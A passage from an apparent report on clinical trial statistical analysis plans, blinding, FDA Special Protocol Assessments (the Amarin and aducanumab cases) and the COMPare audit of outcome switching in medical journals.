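An SAP first defines which participants to analyse. E9 recommends the full analysis set, which is as close as possible to everyone randomised and allows few exclusions, such as patients who never took a dose. Analysts may leave out patients who turn out not to have met an entry criterion only if staff measured that criterion before randomisation, can detect violations objectively, looked equally hard in every group and exclude every violator they find. The alternative, the per protocol set, contains only patients who followed the protocol closely. The second column of the drop-out table is a crude version of it. Most trials plan both analyses, with the full set as the primary one.

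That ranking suits trials meant to show that a drug is better than the comparison treatment. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. In such a trial, patients who abandon either treatment make the two groups look more alike, which helps the sponsor, so the full set is no longer the cautious choice.

E9 gives no universal method for handling missing values. Statisticians can carry a patient's last score forward, or use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. The SAP should name the method and plan a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions.

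Covariates are characteristics such as age, sex or initial severity, and adjusting for them can make an estimate more precise. Each covariate that a team can include or omit doubles the number of possible models, so six candidates give 2⁶ = 64. E9 advises against adjusting the main analysis for anything measured after randomisation, because the treatment may have affected it. If a team doubts whether an adjustment is worthwhile, E9 suggests making the unadjusted result the main one.

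When a trial has several outcomes or compares several doses, the SAP has to control the overall chance of a false positive. It can use the Bonferroni method, or it can test the outcomes in a fixed order, each at 0.05, and stop at the first that fails. The plan has to specify the order, because a team that knew the results could start with an outcome that succeeded.

Testing one outcome repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. If statisticians test an ineffective drug halfway through a trial and again at the end, using a significance threshold of 0.05 both times, that chance is about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests it is about 14%. Trials that allow early stopping therefore require much stronger evidence at the early analyses, and the protocol should contain the schedule of analyses and the stopping rule before anyone sees results by group.

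Researchers have the most freedom with subgroups, because they can divide patients by age, sex, country, hospital or any blood test result. E9 accepts subgroup analyses as evidence if the team planned them as part of the main analysis. It treats all others as exploratory and warns that regulators are unlikely to accept a claim based on them alone.

### How much detail is enough

For almost two decades after E9, statisticians had little guidance on what an SAP should contain. Gamble, Krishan and colleagues asked 39 research funders and regulators for their SAP guidance, and 21 of the 28 that replied had none. The team then surveyed trial statisticians, journal editors, guideline authors, regulators and people from industry in two rounds, which 54 people completed. A panel of 12 experts decided on the items the survey left unresolved. The resulting *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical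 Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials* (2017) lists 55 items.

The list covers everything in the previous part of this section. It also covers details that an author might think too obvious to write down, such as the units of measurement, the visit "windows" (how many days early or late a week-eight visit may be), the coding of adverse events and the software. The person who wrote the SAP, the senior statistician and the chief investigator all sign it. The most contentious item concerned the practice of testing the data first and then choosing the method based on the result. The list still includes alternative methods, in case the data do not fit the assumptions of the planned one.

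An SAP can cover every item and still leave most of the analysis undecided. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2020) collected figures from two reviews of trial protocols. Between 11% and 20% of the protocols did not name a statistical model for the primary outcome, 42% named one but omitted essential details, and 19% let the investigators choose the model by their own judgement after seeing the data. "P-hacking" means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable.

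The Pre-SPEC framework has five points. Investigators should specify the analysis before recruitment begins, name a single primary analysis, and plan each aspect of it, including at least the patients, the model, the covariates and the missing data. They should give enough detail for an outsider to run the analysis alone. Any choice that depends on the data should follow a deterministic rule, so that any two people reach the same result. For example, the plan may prescribe multiple imputation if more than 5% of outcomes are missing and an analysis of complete records otherwise.

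Kahan and colleagues tried the framework on a passage from a trial protocol. Under the original passage, certain variables would stay in the model if they were "significant or quasi-significant", and the outcome would be transformed if necessary. The passage did not define "quasi-significant", describe the transformation or mention patients with no follow-up data. The rewritten version includes all the variables whatever their significance, drops the transformation, explains how to handle the missing patients and ends with the code for the analysis. Writing the code is a good test of a plan, because an instruction like "as appropriate" is too vague to program, and the team can try the code on invented data. A promise to analyse the drop-out example "by intention to treat, with appropriate methods for missing data" would fail the test, because an analyst could use it to defend either column.

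Pre-SPEC is stricter about timing than E9, which lets statisticians refine the SAP until just before unblinding. But Kahan and colleagues want only the analysis of the primary outcome settled before recruitment. *A template for the authoring of statistical analysis plans* (Stevens, Dolley and colleagues, 2023) goes further and recommends writing the whole SAP alongside the protocol, since the work exposes flaws in the design while the team can still fix them. An argument for finishing the SAP later is that nobody can foresee everything that goes wrong in a trial of several years. A team can catch design flaws in time and still adapt to surprises if it writes a complete plan early and records each later change.

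### The order of closing

For a blinded trial, E9 and common practice give this sequence:

1. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators and the trial statistician approve the protocol, with the principal features of the analysis. The statisticians draft the SAP then or during the trial.
2. After the last patient's last measurement, the team carries out a blinded data review. Its members inspect the data without knowing who had which treatment, and decide matters such as which patients broke the rules badly enough to leave the per protocol set.
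3. The statisticians revise the SAP in the light of the review. The people responsible sign and date the final version.
4. Data managers resolve the remaining queries and lock the database, so that nobody can alter the records afterwards without leaving a trace.
5. Whoever holds the randomisation list releases it, and the statisticians run the planned analysis.

The review is safe only as long as the reviewers cannot work out how a decision will affect the comparison. In the drop-out example, they would see that 73 of 200 patients recovered and 22 dropped out, so they could calculate that leaving out the drop-outs raises the overall recovery rate from 36.5% to 41%. They could not see that 14 of the 22 were taking the drug, which is what changes the p-value. But if a drug is known to cause nausea and a dozen patients left because of nausea, a reviewer can make a good guess at their group.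 E9 calls for special care in such cases but doesn't spell out what to do. One option would be to hide the reasons for dropping out from the people who write the rule for drop-outs.

The lock guards against changes to the data after unblinding, as the final SAP does for the method. In the drop-out example, someone who knew the groups could lower the p-value from 0.056 to 0.040 by reclassifying a single treated patient from "not recovered" to "recovered".

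E9 also calls for formal records of when the team finalised the SAP and when it broke the blind. Since US law lets sponsors keep the SAP private until they post results, these records are often the only evidence of the order of events. Some trial units add checks after unblinding. Under *Statistical Considerations* (2026), the procedure of the University of Warwick's clinical trials unit in England, a second statistician reviews the code that derives the primary outcome from the raw data, and the trial statistician reports on a form whether the analysis followed the SAP.

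### Who stays blind

In a double-blind trial, the sponsor's clinical team and anyone who writes or changes the SAP should stay blind until the end, as the patients and medical staff do. A few people need to know earlier which patients are in which group, mainly the statistician who prepares confidential reports for the data monitoring committee, an independent group that watches for harm during the trial. Under E9, statisticians who have done this work should take no part in the blinded review or in changes to the SAP. *The DEVA trial*, the protocol for a British trial comparing dequalinium chloride with antibiotics for a vaginal infection, assigns these reports to a statistician independent of the trial and keeps the trial's own statisticians blind until the SAP is approved and the database is locked.

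Blinding also fails by accident, for example when a file arrives with the treatment column still in it. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from ACRO, the trade association of companies that run trials for sponsors, recommends separating blinded and unblinded roles and controlling who can open which data. It also recommends documenting every unblinding, including accidental ones, and assessing its effect on the results.

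There is little direct evidence that blinding the statistician changes anything. *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* examined 179 trials from a major British funder. Trials with an unblinded statistician were about as likely as the others to report a significant primary result (odds ratio 1.02), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 2.13, so the data are compatible with anything from half the odds to double. The finding may not carry over to a company testing its own product, where the incentives are stronger. Some trialists rely on the argument that an unblinded analyst does little harm. In *Three cluster randomised controlled trials in Portugal, Czechia and the United Kingdom*, the protocol for a trial of social play in schools, the analysts will know the group assignments, but they start work only after the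 database is locked, and a steering committee signs off the SAP before then.

### Why an open-label trial needs its plan earlier

In an open-label trial everyone knows who has which treatment, because the treatments differ too obviously to disguise, as with surgery and pills. The sponsor could therefore compare the groups at any point in the trial. Hemmings, in *Is it ok to access and analyse accumulating data in open-label studies?* (2025), noted that sponsors may want to do this for innocent reasons, such as checking the assumptions behind the sample size or planning the next study, and asked regulators when they would accept it.

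An open-label trial has no unblinding date before which the statisticians could not have known the results, so signing off the SAP in the trial's last month is very weak evidence that they wrote it without that knowledge. The safest time to sign off is before the first randomisation, when there are no data. *Conducting and Analyzing Open-Label Randomized Studies*, from the statistics company Cytel, recommends this and adds that nobody who contributes to the SAP should have access to the accumulating data.

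Teams can also keep their statisticians blind even if everyone at the clinic knows the treatment. In *PRObiotics and SYNbiotics to improve gut health and growth in infants*, the protocol for an open-label trial in Kenya, the statistician writes and tests the analysis programs with made-up group labels. The study team receives the real allocation only after it has locked the database for the primary outcome and three people, including a member of the independent monitoring committee, have signed the SAP. A British kidney trial, described in *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*, has two statisticians. The senior one writes the SAP and stays blind throughout, and the other runs every analysis that requires knowing who is in which group.

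### Changing the plan

Investigators may have good reason to change a plan, for example if a better method becomes available in the software or patients start taking an unforeseen new drug. Kahan and colleagues think investigators should replace a method they no longer consider suitable, provided they document and explain the change. If a blinded review leads to a change in the principal features of the analysis, E9 requires a protocol amendment. For smaller changes, an updated SAP is enough.

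A useful amendment has a version number and date, the reason for the change, and a statement of who had seen what. The list from Gamble and colleagues includes the revision history, a justification for each revision and its timing in relation to interim analyses. For the drop-out example, an entry might read:

> Under version 1.1, dated 4 June, patients who stop treatment because their clinic closes will no longer count as failures, and multiple imputation will replace their missing results. We made this change because two clinics closed in May. The trial statisticians have seen no data by group. The monitoring committee's statistician has seen them but took no part in this change.

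A statistical analysis plan can state exactly who has already seen trial data. *Statistical analysis plan for the Early Youth Engagement in first episode psychosis*, written for a trial of a mental health service, discloses that one named colleague had already seen data separated by coded group, for unrelated work on the COVID-19 pandemic.

A change to the US government's 2020 trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, shows how much such a statement can matter. The original primary outcome was the patient's condition on an eight-point scale at day 15. Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that COVID-19 often lasted longer than doctors had assumed, so a fixed day might miss a real benefit. On 22 March, with 72 patients enrolled, statisticians who knew neither the treatment assignments nor any outcome data proposed time to recovery instead, and the team finalised the amendment on 2 April.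 The public registry did not show the new outcome until mid-April, about two weeks before officials announced a positive result, and the switch looked suspicious to outsiders. The trial report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave the dates, what the investigators knew at each one, and the result on the original outcome, which also favoured remdesivir.

In Study 329, by contrast, the only evidence that GSK added the four measures before unblinding is the company's own word. No public statement explains why it added them or what its staff knew about the data at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was innocent.

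Once the team has broken the blind, it can no longer usefully amend the SAP. Gamble and colleagues treat the blinded review as the last opportunity to amend it. Statisticians may still run new analyses afterwards, and sometimes should, but they have to label them in every report as departures from the plan or additions to it.

### How often trials follow their plans

Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, reviewed all 101 eligible randomised trials published in six leading medical journals between January and April 2018. For 89 of them, they found a protocol or SAP that described the analysis of the primary outcome. They compared the earliest version with the published paper on the patients analysed, the statistical model, the covariates and the handling of missing data. A discrepancy could be a change,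 such as a different model, or an addition, where the plan was loose enough for the investigators to make the choice after seeing the data.

Of the 89 trials, 54 (61%) had at least one unexplained discrepancy, 22 (25%) had none, and 13 (15%) had methods described too poorly to tell. The test for an explanation was generous, because a change counted as explained if it appeared in any later version of the plan, even without a reason. The published paper explained a change for only two trials.

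Cro and colleagues compare their figures with those from Chan and others' older study of Danish trials that ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. The table gives the share of trials with unexplained discrepancies.

| Element | Danish trials, approved 1994–95 | Trials published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 44% | 31% |
| Statistical model | 60% | 35% |
| Covariates | 82% | 26% |
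| Missing data | 80% | 18% |

The later figures are lower on every line, but the comparison makes the recent trials look better than they were. Chan's team looked only at protocols, while Cro's team could also find explanations in SAPs and later versions. Chan's percentages also leave out trials whose documents did not allow a comparison. The 2018 sample came from journals that mostly require authors to submit the protocol, so trials published elsewhere probably do worse.

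Among the 2018 trials, unexplained discrepancies were less common where a separate SAP was available (22 of 46) than where it was not (32 of 43). They were also less common in trials with some commercial funding (11 of 28) than in trials with none (43 of 61), the opposite of what Study 329 would suggest, perhaps because companies preparing for a regulator write fuller plans. Unexpectedly, discrepancies were more common in trials that published their plan before the results (34 of 46) than in those that released it with the paper (20 of 43), possibly because a plan released at the end could have been revised to match the analysis.

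The dates support that suspicion but don't prove it. Of the 46 SAPs, 9 were dated before recruitment began, 13 during recruitment and 13 after it ended, and 11 were undated. Only 11 of the 101 trials stated that the statistician was blind until the SAP was signed off. For most of the others, a reader cannot tell whether a late plan was written blind or written to fit the results.

Dwan, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, found eight studies that had compared statistical analyses across a trial's documents. Three of them reported how often the method differed, with rates from 7% (3 of 42 trials) to 88% (7 of 8). The highest and lowest rates come from small samples with different definitions, so an average would mean little. One result that bears directly on the drop-out example comes from a study by Melander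 and others of trials in applications to market new drugs, where 23 of 25 publications gave only one analysis, usually the per protocol one.

Cro and colleagues counted departures from the plan but did not test whether the departures made treatments look better, so these rates do not measure bias. Some departures will have been improvements that the trial authors did not report. To let readers judge for themselves, Cro and colleagues proposed that journals publish the first and last versions of every protocol and SAP with the paper, along with the code that produced the results.

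## Agreeing the plan with the regulator, and what happens when results miss it

A sponsor can document that it finished its analysis plan before unblinding and still learn years later that the regulator thinks it measured the wrong thing. Since 1997, US sponsors have been able to settle what to measure in advance through a Special Protocol Assessment (SPA). The FDA reviews the protocol of an important trial before the trial starts and, if satisfied, agrees in writing that the design could support an application for approval. The SPA is the closest existing precedent for filing a plan with an outside body before results exist.

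### What the sponsor submits

Congress created the special protocol assessment process in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. According to FDA's guidance for companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the law requires the agency to grant a sponsor's reasonable written request for a meeting to agree the design and size of a trial intended as the main evidence that a drug works. In 2013 Congress extended the process to animal studies of products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents, where trials in people would be unethical or impractical.

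Each request covers one protocol, and the sponsor must submit it before the trial starts. A clinical trial counts as started when the investigators begin to screen or enrol people. The sponsor should normally have met the FDA before submitting the request, so that reviewers know how the trial fits into the drug's development.

The sponsor then sends the full protocol, the reasoning behind it and a list of specific questions. It has to justify the dose, the control group and any unusual entry criteria. It names the primary and secondary outcomes and explains how it will limit the overall chance of a false positive, divide the significance level among any interim analyses, and both reduce missing data and fill in the gaps that remain. If it wants a particular claim on the drug's label, it should identify that claim and the analysis that would support it. The FDA estimates that preparing a request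 takes 15 hours on average, which is little compared with the work of writing the protocol.

### The 45-day review

The FDA aims to answer at least 90% of requests within 45 days. Reviewers focus on the features that determine whether the trial can support approval and do not check the protocol line by line. They can ask for easy corrections during the 45 days. If the sponsor sends unsolicited revisions or a long reply with new material, the FDA normally treats the request as withdrawn, and a revised protocol starts a new 45-day period.

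Reviewers can also consult an advisory committee (a panel of outside experts) or individual consultants. If they do, they must tell the sponsor about the delay within the first 45 days, and they aim to reply within 45 days of receiving the advice. Committee discussions are generally closed to the public because the protocol contains commercial secrets.

The review ends with a letter that records either an agreement or the reasons for not reaching one. A sponsor without an agreement may revise the protocol, ask for another meeting or go ahead with the trial. The process is voluntary, and the FDA judges the results on their merits with or without an agreement.

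### What an agreement commits the FDA to

An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as the entry criteria, dose, outcomes and planned analyses, but not every detail of the protocol or whether one successful trial will be enough. It does not guarantee that the FDA will approve the drug, or even accept the application for review, because the agency still has to weigh the size of the benefit, the harms and the rest of the application.

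The U.S. Code (2020) requires the FDA to put the agreement in writing and add it to the administrative record. Once testing begins, the agreement can change if the sponsor consents in writing, which usually happens when both sides want to improve the trial. Otherwise, it can change only if the director of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" crucial to judging whether the drug is safe and effective has emerged since testing began.

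The FDA gives four examples of such an issue: 

- data that cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients;
- a safety concern about the drug or its class;
- a fundamental change in how doctors diagnose or manage the disease;
- false statements or omissions by the sponsor that undermine the design.

The list is open-ended. BIO (2016), the biotechnology industry's trade association, had asked for a fuller description of the phrase in its comments on the draft guidance, because companies could not otherwise judge how much they could rely on an agreement.

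Before rescinding an agreement, the director has to notify the sponsor in writing, give reasons and offer a meeting. If the director goes ahead, the sponsor is entitled to another meeting and can then appeal to more senior officials.

The table applies these rules to the invented depression trial, assuming the FDA agreed to average change in HAM-D score at week eight as the primary outcome.

| What happens | Position under the agreement |
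|---|---|
| The trial succeeds on the agreed outcome | The FDA cannot object to the design, but still decides whether to approve the drug |
| It succeeds, but outside research shows that the outcome is a poor guide to patients' health | The FDA can rescind the agreement |
| It fails on the agreed outcome, but more patients on the drug count as responders | The agreement gives the sponsor no claim based on responders, but the FDA may consider them |
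| The sponsor replaces the agreed outcome without consent | The FDA is no longer bound and reviews the results as it would any others |

The last two rows matter most for selective reporting. An agreement limits the FDA's freedom to reject a design it has accepted, but does not require the agency to reject results that depart from the plan. The agency says it may still approve a product based on the data submitted, even if the sponsor breaks the agreement.

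### How often the FDA makes and withdraws agreements

FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 133 requests under this process, up from 107 the year before but below the high of 167 in fiscal year 2022. Reviewers answered 102 of the 107 requests from fiscal year 2024 on time. These totals also include animal cancer studies and shelf-life tests, and the report doesn't give the number of requests that ended in agreement.

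The FDA rarely rescinds these agreements. It says its drug centre made more than 1,000 of them between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1%. Rosebraugh (2015), a senior official, gave a similar rate under oath in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, counting ten rescissions among about 1,000 agreements over seven years.

A company whose trial succeeds may face a higher than 1% risk that the FDA rescinds its agreement, because many agreed trials fail or stop early, leaving the FDA little reason to rescind. Rescinding does the most harm when the trial has met its outcome and the company is counting on approval, as Amarin was in 2013.

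### Amarin: the trial succeeded and the FDA withdrew its agreement

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels, above 500 milligrams per decilitre, who are at risk of inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people with levels between 200 and 499 who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Doctors treat this group mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

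A trial that counts heart attacks needs thousands of patients and several years, whereas triglycerides respond within weeks. In July 2009 the FDA therefore agreed to a 12-week trial called ANCHOR, with the change in triglycerides as its primary outcome. Triglycerides were a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. The agency also required Amarin to begin REDUCE-IT, a trial that counted heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and to enrol at least half of that trial's patients before applying for the new use. Amarin estimated that this condition cost more than $100 million and caused a delay of more than 16 months.

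ANCHOR met its agreed outcome. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to the placebo group, and the FDA has never disputed the result. Amarin applied for the new use in February 2013.

By then the case for the surrogate had weakened. Rosebraugh described three large trials in which researchers added a second drug to a statin. The added drug lowered triglycerides in each trial but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events.

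| Trial | Added drug | Results made public |
|---|---|---|
| ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate | March 2010 |
| AIM-HIGH | Niacin | December 2011 |
| HPS2-THRIVE | Niacin with a drug to reduce flushing | March 2013 |

AIM-HIGH had 3,414 patients and stopped early because niacin was not working. HPS2-THRIVE had 25,673, so it was much more likely to detect a modest benefit. On 16 October 2013 an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT finished, and the agency rescinded the ANCHOR agreement 13 days later.

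Amarin cut its staff by half that October and began an appeal. It argued that the committee had voted on the wrong question and would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked about the use the agreement covered. The company also objected that fenofibrate and niacin belong to different drug classes from Vascepa and work differently. It pointed to a Japanese trial, JELIS, in which patients who took the same fatty acid with a statin had 19% fewer major coronary events than patients on a statin alone.

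The FDA replied that JELIS was open-label and used low statin doses, and that its result depended heavily on unstable angina, a diagnosis that involves more judgement than a heart attack. Triglycerides in the two JELIS groups also differed by only about 5%, which seemed too little to explain a 19% reduction in events. If the fatty acid did protect the heart, it might do so in some other way, and JELIS would then be weak evidence for triglycerides as a surrogate.

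Amarin's appeal failed. The FDA at first refused to review it on procedural grounds, according to FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*. The reviewing division then declined to reconsider, and two higher levels of the agency upheld the decision, the last in September 2014. In April 2015 the FDA formally declined to approve the new use. Amarin sued for the right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results, and a federal judge granted it preliminary relief that August, but the ruling did not restore the agreement.

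There is a strong case for what the FDA did. It had accepted triglycerides as a stand-in for heart disease, and three trials had since given it reason to doubt the connection. Holding it to the 2009 agreement would have forced it to accept a rationale it no longer believed, for a drug that people who felt healthy might take for decades. It also applied its new view to other companies, removing the corresponding use from the labels of the fenofibrate drug Trilipix and the niacin drug Niaspan by June 2015.

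The FDA's timing is harder to defend. The ACCORD-Lipid results came out only eight months after the agreement. When the two sides amended the agreement two months later, in May 2010, they kept triglycerides as the primary outcome. In 2011 the FDA kept Trilipix's use with statins on the label, partly because the two niacin trials were still running. The agency therefore had grounds to warn Amarin that the agreement might not last, while the company was still spending money to meet its conditions.

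In REDUCE-IT, reported in 2018, 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a major cardiovascular event over about five years, compared with 22.0% on placebo. In December 2019, the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk. Some cardiologists think the mineral oil in the placebo harmed the control group and exaggerated the difference. Amarin was probably right about its drug, but later trials also supported the FDA's doubts about triglycerides. STRENGTH in 2020 and PROMINENT in 2022 tested other drugs that lower triglycerides and found no reduction in events.

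### Aducanumab: the trials stopped for futility and the FDA approved the drug

In the aducanumab case, by contrast, the results did not meet the plan, and the FDA approved the drug on a different measure. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two trials of identical design in 2015, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in total. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo. The primary outcome was the change over 78 weeks on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning on which a higher score means worse dementia.

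The plan included a futility analysis, an interim check of whether the trials were worth continuing. Statisticians calculated the conditional power, which is the probability that a trial will end with a significant result given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Biogen would stop the trials if the conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The calculation used data from 1,748 patients who could have completed 78 weeks by late December 2018. The results met this condition, and Biogen stopped the trials on 21 March 2019.

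Patients had continued to attend visits while the statisticians worked, so by March there were more data. In October 2019 Biogen announced that the larger dataset, with 2,066 patients who had been enrolled long enough to complete 78 weeks, gave a different result. The table shows the differences from placebo given in the trial report, published in 2022. Negative numbers favour the drug.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
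|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| High dose compared with placebo | −0.39 (p = 0.012) | +0.03 (p = 0.833) |
| Low dose compared with placebo | −0.26 (p = 0.090) | −0.18 (p = 0.225) |

In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than patients on placebo, whereas in ENGAGE they declined slightly more. The futility analysis missed this partly because the plan assumed that identically designed trials would behave alike, and so predicted the remaining results from the average of the two. EMERGE was starting to look positive but ENGAGE was not, and their average looked too weak to suggest that the trials would succeed.

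Going back to the data after a futility stop was not improper in itself. A futility rule saves money and spares patients from continuing in a trial that is unlikely to succeed, and ignoring it does not raise the chance of a false positive. The EMERGE result was also on the prespecified outcome, so Biogen had not switched to a scale that gave a better result.

The difficulty was what to do about ENGAGE. If a drug does nothing, the chance that one trial finds a significant benefit is 2.5%. The chance that two trials both do is 0.0625%, but the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. A sponsor that plans two trials and then relies on whichever succeeds loses nearly all the protection the second trial was meant to provide. EMERGE's p-value was well below 0.05, and a useless drug would produce a result that good in at least one of two trials only about 1.2% of the time. But a simple average of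 the two trials gives a difference of 0.18 points in the drug's favour, with a p-value of about 0.1.

Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to dose. In 2017 it had raised the target dose for patients with a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. ENGAGE had enrolled faster, so fewer of its patients received the full course at the higher dose. Among patients who enrolled late enough to receive it, the drug slowed decline by 30% in EMERGE and 27% in ENGAGE. The explanation is biologically plausible, but Biogen selected this subgroup after unblinding, to explain a result it already knew. It also fits poorly with the ENGAGE results, in which the low dose did better than the high dose. The difference could also be due to chance, since two identical trials would differ by this much about one time in twenty.

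The FDA's clinical reviewers considered EMERGE persuasive, but the agency's statistical reviewer concluded that the evidence did not show a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given the other data. Ten of the 11 members voted no and one was uncertain.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab without resolving that question. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid on brain scans, which the trials had measured in a subset of patients. On the high dose, amyloid fell by 71% in EMERGE and by 59% in ENGAGE, where patients on that dose did no better than patients on placebo. An FDA official had told the advisory committee the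 previous November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy, so the committee never voted on the basis for the approval.

Supporters of the decision could point out that Alzheimer's patients had few options, that Congress had created accelerated approval for such diseases, and that the FDA required a further trial to confirm the benefit. Later evidence also gave the surrogate some support. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, met its prespecified primary outcome on the same scale, with a difference of 0.45 points.

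But that evidence did not exist in 2021, and it does not settle whether aducanumab itself works. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early. The approval also made analysis plans less useful, because a sponsor has less reason to accept a negative result on its primary outcome if it can hope that the regulator will turn to another measurement.

### Who can object when the regulator departs from the plan

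Filing a plan lets the regulator see departures from it, but does not stop the regulator from accepting them or making its own. The FDA knew from the aducanumab protocols that amyloid was not the primary outcome, but still approved the drug because it reduced amyloid. In the Amarin case, the FDA agreed to the trial's outcome and later changed its mind about what that outcome meant. A body that received AI developers' protocols could do the same unless its rules limited how it could use the results.

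A departure from the agreed plan is easier to justify when the reason for it comes from outside the trial. The FDA's doubts about ANCHOR came from three trials of other drugs, and would have applied whatever ANCHOR had found. Biogen drew its explanation of ENGAGE from the same data it was trying to explain. Outside evidence can still arrive at a convenient moment, or the regulator can be slow to act on it, but nobody can select it by searching through the trial's results.

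The SPA rules give the sponsor good protection against an unjustified change. Because Amarin had an agreement, the FDA could not simply tell it that triglycerides were no longer good enough. The agency had to give written reasons and hear appeals, though its own officials decided them. The rules offer no similar protection against a departure in the sponsor's favour, because the company has no reason to complain and patients and competitors are not parties to the agreement.

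Outsiders also have less information, because committee discussions of proposed protocols are generally private and the public often learns of an agreement only when the company announces it. The aducanumab dispute became public mainly because the trials were registered, Biogen had announced the futility stop, and the FDA had held an open advisory committee meeting on the application. The committee could not block the approval, and three of its members resigned in protest within days. In December 2022 the staff of two congressional committees criticised how closely FDA officials had worked with Biogen after the trials stopped.

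## Checking the published report against the plan

The FDA judges a drug on the sponsor's full application, but most doctors learn about a trial from a journal article, and no regulator routinely checks whether the article reports the outcomes that the investigators planned. That check is left to the journal's editors and peer reviewers. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, tested how well they did it by examining every randomised trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. If the authors had departed from their plan without saying so, the team wrote to the journal to correct the record. Earlier audits had published overall rates of misreporting but not their findings on each outcome in each trial, so authors and editors had few specific findings to answer.

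The team's standard was CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for articles about randomised trials that 585 journals endorsed. The 2010 edition required authors to define all their prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, and to report and explain any changes to them after the trial began. CONSORT's public list of endorsers included all five journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

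### How the team checked a trial

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, in *COMPare*, the project's main paper, published in 2019, described the procedure:

1. One researcher collected the article, its appendices, the registry entry and the protocol.
2. The researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that showed the original outcomes. Failing that, the researcher took the last version of the registry entry from before the start, using the registry's archive.
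3. The researcher copied every primary and secondary outcome from that document onto a data sheet.
4. The researcher read the article and appendices in full and marked each planned outcome as correctly reported, reported at a different rank, or missing. The sheet also listed any new outcome that the authors had not declared as new.
5. If the authors had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.
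6. A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior academic then repeated the whole extraction with the team. Before calling an outcome missing, they searched the article for key terms and went through every results table.
7. If any discrepancy remained, the team sent the journal a letter that stated the facts without guessing at motives, and put the data sheet on its website.

COMPare accepted any change that authors declared, so it tested whether they disclosed their changes, not whether the changes were wise.

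COMPare (2016) checked the *JAMA* paper on the ERASE trial against the trial's plan, which listed 3 primary and 37 secondary outcomes. The paper correctly reported all 3 primary outcomes and 21 of the secondary ones, left out the other 16, and added 6 that were not in the plan.

The team treated each time point as a separate outcome, because a treatment can look better at one time than another. In ASTRAL-1, a hepatitis C trial in NEJM, the authors registered one measure of the virus at up to eight weeks of treatment but reported it at two and four weeks. They also registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome but reported it as a secondary one.

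Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The researchers also had to work fast, because *The Lancet* accepted letters for only two weeks after publication and NEJM for three.

### What the team found

The team assessed 67 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Public protocol from before the trial | Letters published |
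|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 6.4 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 8.3 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 111 (70%) | 4.1 | 7 | 0 of 11 |
| *Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 141 of 218 (65%) | 8.0 | 3 | 16 of 20 |
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 190 of 404 (47%) | 2.9 | 19 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 29 | 23 of 58 |

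Authors misreported 23 primary outcomes, omitting 19 and reporting 4 at a lower rank. They declared only 13.7% of the new outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared.

The team had to write letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). That figure is easy to misread, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter and the average trial had 12. Even if authors reported each outcome correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, 72% of trials with 12 outcomes would need a letter. The outcome-level figures are a better guide, and omitting a primary outcome is more serious than omitting the twelfth secondary outcome.

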